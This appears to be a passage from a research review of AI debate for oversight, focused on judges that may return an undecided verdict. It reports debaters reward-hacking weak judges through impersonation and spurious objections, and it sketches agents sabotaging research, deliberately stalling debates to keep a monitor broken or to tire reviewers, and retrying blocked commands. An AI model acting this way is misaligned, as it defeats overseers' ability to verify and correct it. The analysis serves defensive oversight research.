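In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that it rejected stayed about the same. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong solution does more damage in training because it rewards flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Accepting a false case is also the more serious error under the two-debate rule.

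In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. The judges also checked the solutions much less often once they had a critic's opinion. They treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself instead of verifying it. A judge that abstained whenever such a critic objected would leave questions undecided for no good reason.

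With only five pairings, it is hard to know which difference between the models matters. In the paper, Elasky and colleagues say that the critic's advantage over the judge predicts where debate helps, but the judge's raw ability doesn't. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a forum version they rewrote in June, they instead say that whether debate helps depends on whether the judge is above a certain level of ability.

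The critics in this study had no reward to pursue, so it can't show what happens when a critic learns to win.

### Training against a fixed judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model to play both roles in a debate, Alice and Bob. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge provides the rewards. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticised her solution, and a weaker judge, which stayed the same throughout training, decided whether her final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining share.

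When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to convince the judge without being right. Less than a third of the way through training, she was impersonating the judge or Bob in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One example is a puzzle about nine letters. During the day, a boss puts them on top of a secretary's pile in numerical order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice noted that any of letters 1 to 7 might be left, assumed that letter 9 always came next, and answered 2^7, or 128. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or it might arrive after some of the others had been typed. Each set of k letters left from the first seven allows k + 2 orders, and adding these up over all the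 sets gives 704.

The judge accepted 128 and called the reasoning sound. The argument had a single unjustified assumption that an attentive opponent could have pointed out, so it wasn't obfuscated. A judge who demanded a complete case should have refused it.

With Bob in the game, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues rewarded her using the answer key. The gain was small, but her accuracy then levelled off instead of falling. In one debate, Alice found where the slope of a cubic curve could be zero and wrongly concluded that the equation had three positive solutions. Bob pointed out that it had only one real solution, and the judge ruled against her.

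The judge's one rule about completeness was to mark Alice's solution incorrect if she cited an advanced result without proving it. An undecided outcome needs standards like this, but here the judge had to mark a correct answer with a missing proof as wrong rather than undecided. The judge had the same instruction when Alice trained alone, so the rule can't explain why debate worked better. It also didn't stop her from winning with the letter puzzle, where she cited nothing.

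Kenton and colleagues tried debates that permitted draws. They report in one sentence, without figures, that these preliminary runs did about as well as training without Bob, or worse. The same sentence covers runs in which the critic was a fixed model, and they conclude that Alice and Bob need to train together. That conclusion fits the runs with fixed critics better than the runs with draws. The result is slight evidence that allowing draws may make training less effective, but they don't give the payoff for a draw or the share of debates that ended in one, so it is impossible to tell why.

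Their voting data could support a better test. A four-to-four split already gives each debater a score of 0.5, halfway between a win and a loss. A researcher could treat any split closer than seven to one as undecided and check the remaining decisions against the answer key. This would probably work badly for a judge that Alice had learned to fool, because eight votes from the same model are likely to share the same mistakes.

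### Critics who block correct answers

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 50–150 words. Even then, he used bold text and quibbled about the wording of problems. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But he got more reward by attacking them, and eventually he almost stopped conceding.

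In their post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob, the critic, may lie, because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. That is reasonable if the debate only supplies rewards, but much less so if an overseer wants to rely on the verdict, since a lying critic could prevent nearly every correct answer from being established.

A similar problem appeared in *Research update: RL on Debate Games*, which Wells, Velja and colleagues published in July 2026. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to school competition problems. With a weaker Llama model as judge, the proposer's solutions became more accurate than when it trained without a critic, though less accurate than when it trained with an answer key. But after about 50 training steps in the longer version of the debate, the judge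 began rejecting many more correct solutions.

The critic had learned to write that a solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof", whether or not this was true. In the longer debates, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. These results come from a single run of each protocol, but they illustrate how a trained critic can block decisions with objections that the judge can't check.

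Wells and colleagues used a judge that made a three-way decision, but they weren't sure the decision's meaning was right for this setting. They don't explain in the text what the third option was, so we can't count this as an experiment on abstention. They suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time.

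An extra round helped in some of the other experiments. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, letting Alice answer Bob's critique improved both the judgements and her accuracy. Her rebuttals were often shouty and accusatory, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals didn't help when the debaters were untrained, so rebuttals may matter mainly once debaters have learned to exploit the judge.

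Gould, Martin and colleagues also found, in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), that more rounds made the judge harder to fool. They imitated training by generating several responses and picking those that did best with the judge. Optimising the critic as well as the proposer made no measurable difference, which seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' conclusion that the two must learn together. But long training can produce behaviour that was originally too rare to appear among several sampled responses.

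These results don't settle how common obfuscated arguments are, because debaters found easier ways to win, such as impersonating the judge or making baseless accusations. While those tricks work, training gives a model little incentive to learn something as elaborate as an argument with a flaw nobody can find. Obfuscation might appear only after developers have made the judge resistant to cruder methods.

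Kenton and colleagues found that Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded him for judging solutions himself. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. This hints at the difficulty an honest debater has with an obfuscated argument, which is knowing the answer but being unable to convince the judge. But Bob's slow improvement may just have been due to a noisy or stubborn judge.

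### What a test of abstention would measure

A proper test would give the same debates to two judges, one who has to pick a side and one who can return ⊥. The first thing to measure is the share of questions that the second judge decides, and the next is the error rate among those decisions. Researchers would then have to measure both again after training a debater to obfuscate. These invented results for 1,000 questions show why they need all of these figures:

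| Debaters | Decided correctly | Decided wrongly | Undecided | Error rate among decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 600 | 30 | 370 | 4.8% |
| Trained to obfuscate, strict judge | 400 | 20 | 580 | 4.8% |
| Trained to obfuscate, lenient judge | 550 | 150 | 300 | 21.4% |

Obfuscation reduces the strict judge's correct decisions by a third, but the decisions it still makes are as reliable as before. The lenient judge decides even more questions than it did with ordinary debaters, and this increase would look like progress to anyone who didn't know the correct answers.

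Telling a model to be deceptive isn't enough to create an obfuscating debater. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to hide a subtle mistake in her solution and present a wrong answer, but still rewarded her for convincing the judge. At first she complied, though she sometimes mentioned the instruction in her solution. As training went on, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, because that was an easier way to win. A test of obfuscation would have to reward a debater only when the judge accepts a wrong answer, or assign it the wrong side, as Michael and colleagues did.

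Researchers would also have to confirm that the resulting arguments were obfuscated. They could give each argument to fresh copies of the honest debater, with more time and no opponent, and see whether any could find the flaw. If the copies found it easily, the original debater had simply debated badly. Barnes and Christiano never carried out this check systematically on their physics arguments.

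The test would need many debates. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong, a judge would have to make about 300 decisions without an error. If it decided only a fifth of the questions, that would take 1,500 debates. Michael and colleagues needed about seven months to collect 154 debates between people. Debates between models are far cheaper. Wells and colleagues estimated that a training step with 512 debates cost about $2.50, so 1,500 debates would cost less than $10.

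## What an overseer can do with an undecided debate

Whether an undecided verdict (⊥) is safe depends on the action that follows it. Suppose the question is whether some code contains a backdoor, and neither debater establishes a case. If the developer's policy is to release code unless someone finds a backdoor, the developer will release this code, just as it would after a wrong "no". The bound of ε on a three-way verdict limits how often the judge decides wrongly, but not how often the developer does something harmful when the judge hasn't decided.

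Holding the code back is the safer default in this example. But if the code fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, holding it back does damage too.

### Four responses to ⊥

The simplest response is to refuse the proposed action, but the overseer then loses every good proposal that the debaters couldn't show was good. In a forum discussion of work by UK AISI, Irving accepted that a protocol that reports uncertainty won't be competitive if too many of the questions people need help with fall outside its range. A later reply called this a "capability cap", because the AI systems know things that people can't use. The cap would be tolerable unless success depended on that knowledge, as it might in a contest between AI systems.

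The overseer can also ask for a new argument. This works when there is a better argument for the claim, such as one that uses several independent trials instead of a long proof. But it requires another debate, which gives a false claim another chance to pass.

With more computation, the judge can accept arguments that are more fragile at the same error rate. Under the ρ^d scaling of Li and colleagues, doubling the permitted fragility of a three-level debate takes about eight times as many debates. More computation doesn't help with knowledge that nobody can turn into an argument.

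Finally, the overseer can pass the question to people, who may have to run an experiment or consult an expert. People can also stop paying attention when they review many requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated alternative. Its testers also had no warning that a request might be unusual, so a reviewer who knows that a debate ended undecided might check more carefully than they did.

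*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to reviewers can make a system less safe, because routine cases use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a Microsoft proposal to show people only high-impact or uncertain actions. An undecided debate is one way to identify uncertain actions, but this saves attention only if few debates end undecided.

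*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) stud"ies how often an AI system must consult a mentor when a single mistake could be irreparable. In the worst case, a system that doesn't keep asking is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The rate of asking can fall towards zero if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. By analogy, an overseer could reuse human rulings on undecided questions, but new research questions may have few close precedents.

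### A safety case for an AI researcher

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving (2025), describes a setting where these choices would matter. An AI company uses an agent to do AI research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. They train the agent through debate and continue the training while it works. To argue that this is safe, they have to defend four claims:

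1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit during deployment.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim requires a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments. To defend the claim, Buhl and colleagues have to show first that debate gives nearly the same answers as exploring every branch would, and then that those answers are mostly true. Obfuscated arguments break the first step, so Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate and accept that it will give no answer to unstable questions.

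They note that the protocol isn't very useful if this happens often, but don't work out how it would affect the rest of the safety case, so the consequences below are inferences.

The fourth claim is the most vulnerable to undecided debates. Buhl and colleagues argue that effective sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent can't take that many in one run. Suppose Z is 100 and the agent takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, which gives 10 bad actions on average. If debates about another 5% of its actions end undecided and the agent carries them out anyway, up to 500 more could be bad. Since Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if it had the worst possible result, they would have to count all 500, which is more than Z.

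Refusing those actions would restore the limit, but debates in the datacentre seem only to provide training rewards, so the agent may already have acted by the time a debate ends undecided. Developers would have to hold the debate on each proposed action before the agent carried it out. Buhl and colleagues suggest this for settings where a few mistakes could be disastrous. One of them agreed in the forum discussion that the fourth claim was the weakest part of the sketch, partly because the agent might interfere with the safeguards.

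The third claim would also be weaker. If debates on certain questions always end undecided, they provide almost no training signal, so the agent's behaviour on those questions could drift without correction.

The final paper gets a stricter check. Developers run n debates on it and use it only if it "comes out true" every time, so a single undecided debate rules it out. Suppose a flawless paper makes 30 claims, and the debaters have an independent 98% chance of establishing each one. They then have a 55% chance of establishing the whole paper. If the chance for each claim falls to 90%, only about 4% of such papers get through, so the developers would be safe from false papers but would get very little research done.

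### A thousand proposed actions

Whether to let the judge return ⊥ (undecided) depends on how much harm mistakes and delays do. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are safe and 100 are harmful. The debaters can make a decisive case for 60% of each kind, and the judge gets 5% of those cases wrong. For the other 40%, a judge who must answer "safe" or "harmful" is right 75% of the time, while a judge who can also return ⊥ does so every time.

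Let each harmful action that goes ahead cost 100. The table compares two costs for blocking a safe action, 1 when delay is cheap and 10 when it is expensive:

| Rule | Harmful actions that go ahead | Safe actions blocked | Total cost, cheap delay | Total cost, expensive delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced verdict | 13 | 117 | 1,417 | 2,470 |
| ⊥, then refuse | 3 | 387 | 687 | 4,170 |
| ⊥, then go ahead | 43 | 27 | 4,327 | 4,570 |
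| ⊥, then attentive reviewers | 11 | 27 | 1,127 | 1,370 |
| ⊥, then tired reviewers | 38 | 27 | 3,827 | 4,070 |

Attentive reviewers catch 32 of the 40 harmful actions whose debates end undecided, while tired reviewers catch five, close to the rate in Anthropic's study. Both groups approve every safe action. The totals don't include the reviewers' time.

When delay does little harm, refusing undecided actions leads to less than half the loss of forcing a verdict. When delay does a lot of harm, forcing a verdict is better than refusing, because the judge's guesses on hard questions are usually right and an undecided outcome (⊥) discards them. The two rules perform equally when the loss from blocking a safe action is about 3.7. Attentive reviewers are the best choice when delay does a lot of harm, but tired reviewers are worse than a forced verdict whether delay does a little harm or a lot.

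Suppose the debaters learn to obfuscate, and the share of questions they can decide falls from 60% to 30%. If delay does little harm, the loss from refusing undecided actions rises only from 687 to about 794, while the loss from forced verdicts rises from 1,417 to 2,071. But the three-way judge approves half as many safe actions, about 257 instead of 513.

### Questions left undecided on purpose

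A debate can end undecided because the debaters choose not to establish a claim, as well as because they can't. Suppose the agent has to assess a repair to the software that monitors it, and would prefer the monitor to stay broken. If both debaters hold back their best arguments, the debate ends undecided, and an overseer who refuses undecided changes leaves the monitor broken. Refusing undecided changes discourages debaters from holding back only when the agent wants the change.

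Scoring may not discourage debaters from holding back to produce a draw either. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a debater that holds back a winning case scores 1 less, but its opponent scores 1 more. Two copies of the same model that act to maximise their combined score lose nothing by drawing.

Buhl and colleagues describe a related problem, exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some well-rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Their safety case needs evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards, and they say nobody yet knows how to get it. They suggest, among other ideas, training one debater further while keeping the other fixed. Developers could adapt this to undecided questions by training a debater specifically to settle them. If it soon succeeded, the original debaters could probably have settled the questions too.

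A critic in the forum discussion thought that a complete solution would demand too much, because the AI system would have to reveal anything it knew that people could check, even a secret password they could never find by trial and error. The critic considered this almost as hard as aligning the system.

An agent could also leave harmless questions undecided to wear out the reviewers before it proposed something dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. An overseer could look for unusual patterns, such as debates about monitoring software ending undecided three times as often as debates about equally complex code. That would justify an investigation, though monitoring software might just be harder to argue about.

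### Repeated attempts

Asking for another argument after each ⊥ weakens the error bound. If a false claim passes each attempt with probability ε, and the attempts are independent, then:

P(the claim passes at least once in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε at 1%, ten attempts give a false claim a 9.6% chance, and 69 attempts give it an even chance.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. An argument that one judge refuses may therefore be unlikely to persuade the next, in which case the formula overstates the risk of resubmitting it. But a debater who changes the argument each time can learn what the judge accepts. If ε holds for every argument, regardless of earlier attempts, the total risk is still at most kε. If ε is only an average,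 the debater may eventually find an argument the judge always accepts.

Iyengar also gives a formula for a system that tries repeatedly and abstains if the verifier accepts nothing. Suppose 10% of an agent's solutions to a research problem are correct, and the judge accepts 30% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. With one attempt, the overseer accepts a correct solution 3% of the time and a wrong one 0.9% of the time. If the overseer allows up to 50 attempts and takes the first solution that passes, these figures rise to 66% and 20%. An accepted solution is correct 77% of the time, regardless of the number of attempts allowed.

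In practice, later successes may be less reliable than early ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), models wrote programs until one passed a set of imperfect tests or they reached a limit on attempts. A correct program earned 1, a wrong program that passed incurred a penalty, and reaching the limit without a pass scored 0, much like an undecided debate followed by refusal. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder, so a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. Even when computation was free, the best limit was often below ten attempts. For weak models it could be zero if the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a correct one. The study used older models, and its verifier was a set of tests rather than a debate.

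An overseer who wants to allow ten attempts can keep the total risk at 1% by limiting the risk of each attempt to 0.1%. If a false conclusion requires at least 5% of the steps to be false, the judge then needs 135 random checks per attempt instead of 90. Reworded versions of the same claim have to count toward the ten attempts, or a debater could reset the count by rephrasing it.

Anthropic's coding agent has a limit of this kind. When the automated check blocks a command, the agent can try another route, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it needs manual approval again. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. If its misses were independent, an agent that tried three such commands would get at least one through about 30% of the time.

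### What the judge has already read

A judge who leaves a debate undecided has still heard what the debaters said. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can establish that it is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also forms a belief about the cause, which wasn't under debate.

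They analyse this in a form of doubly-efficient debate, where Alice reports a probability in every round and shifts it slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact. If the shift is small enough, she wins about as often as she would with unbiased reports. The information she conveys about the fact grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift, until it approaches the judge's initial uncertainty about the fact.

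For example, suppose the debate produces 10,000 random yes-or-no answers, each with a 50% chance of being yes. Alice raises the chance to 51% if neglect caused the damage and lowers it to 49% if it didn't. No single answer reveals much, but there will be around 5,100 or 4,900 yes answers in total, and a reader who guesses from that total will be right about 98% of the time. The guarantee that Alice keeps her chance of winning covers only shifts below 1/2,400, so the same reliability would take almost six million answers. In ordinary language, though, a debater has far more freedom to choose and present evidence.

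The verifier in their protocol always reaches a decision, so applying the result to undecided debates is an inference. If the debate about the bridge ended undecided, an official who had read it might still dismiss the maintenance team. Each new attempt would also add rounds, so ten undecided debates could convey about as much as one debate ten times as long.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge small errors that lean the same way over many rounds. This catches smaller biases but gives the verifier more work. They also suggest restricting who can read the transcript. After an undecided debate, an overseer could send the question to people who haven't read the arguments, but those people would also miss any honest evidence from the debate.
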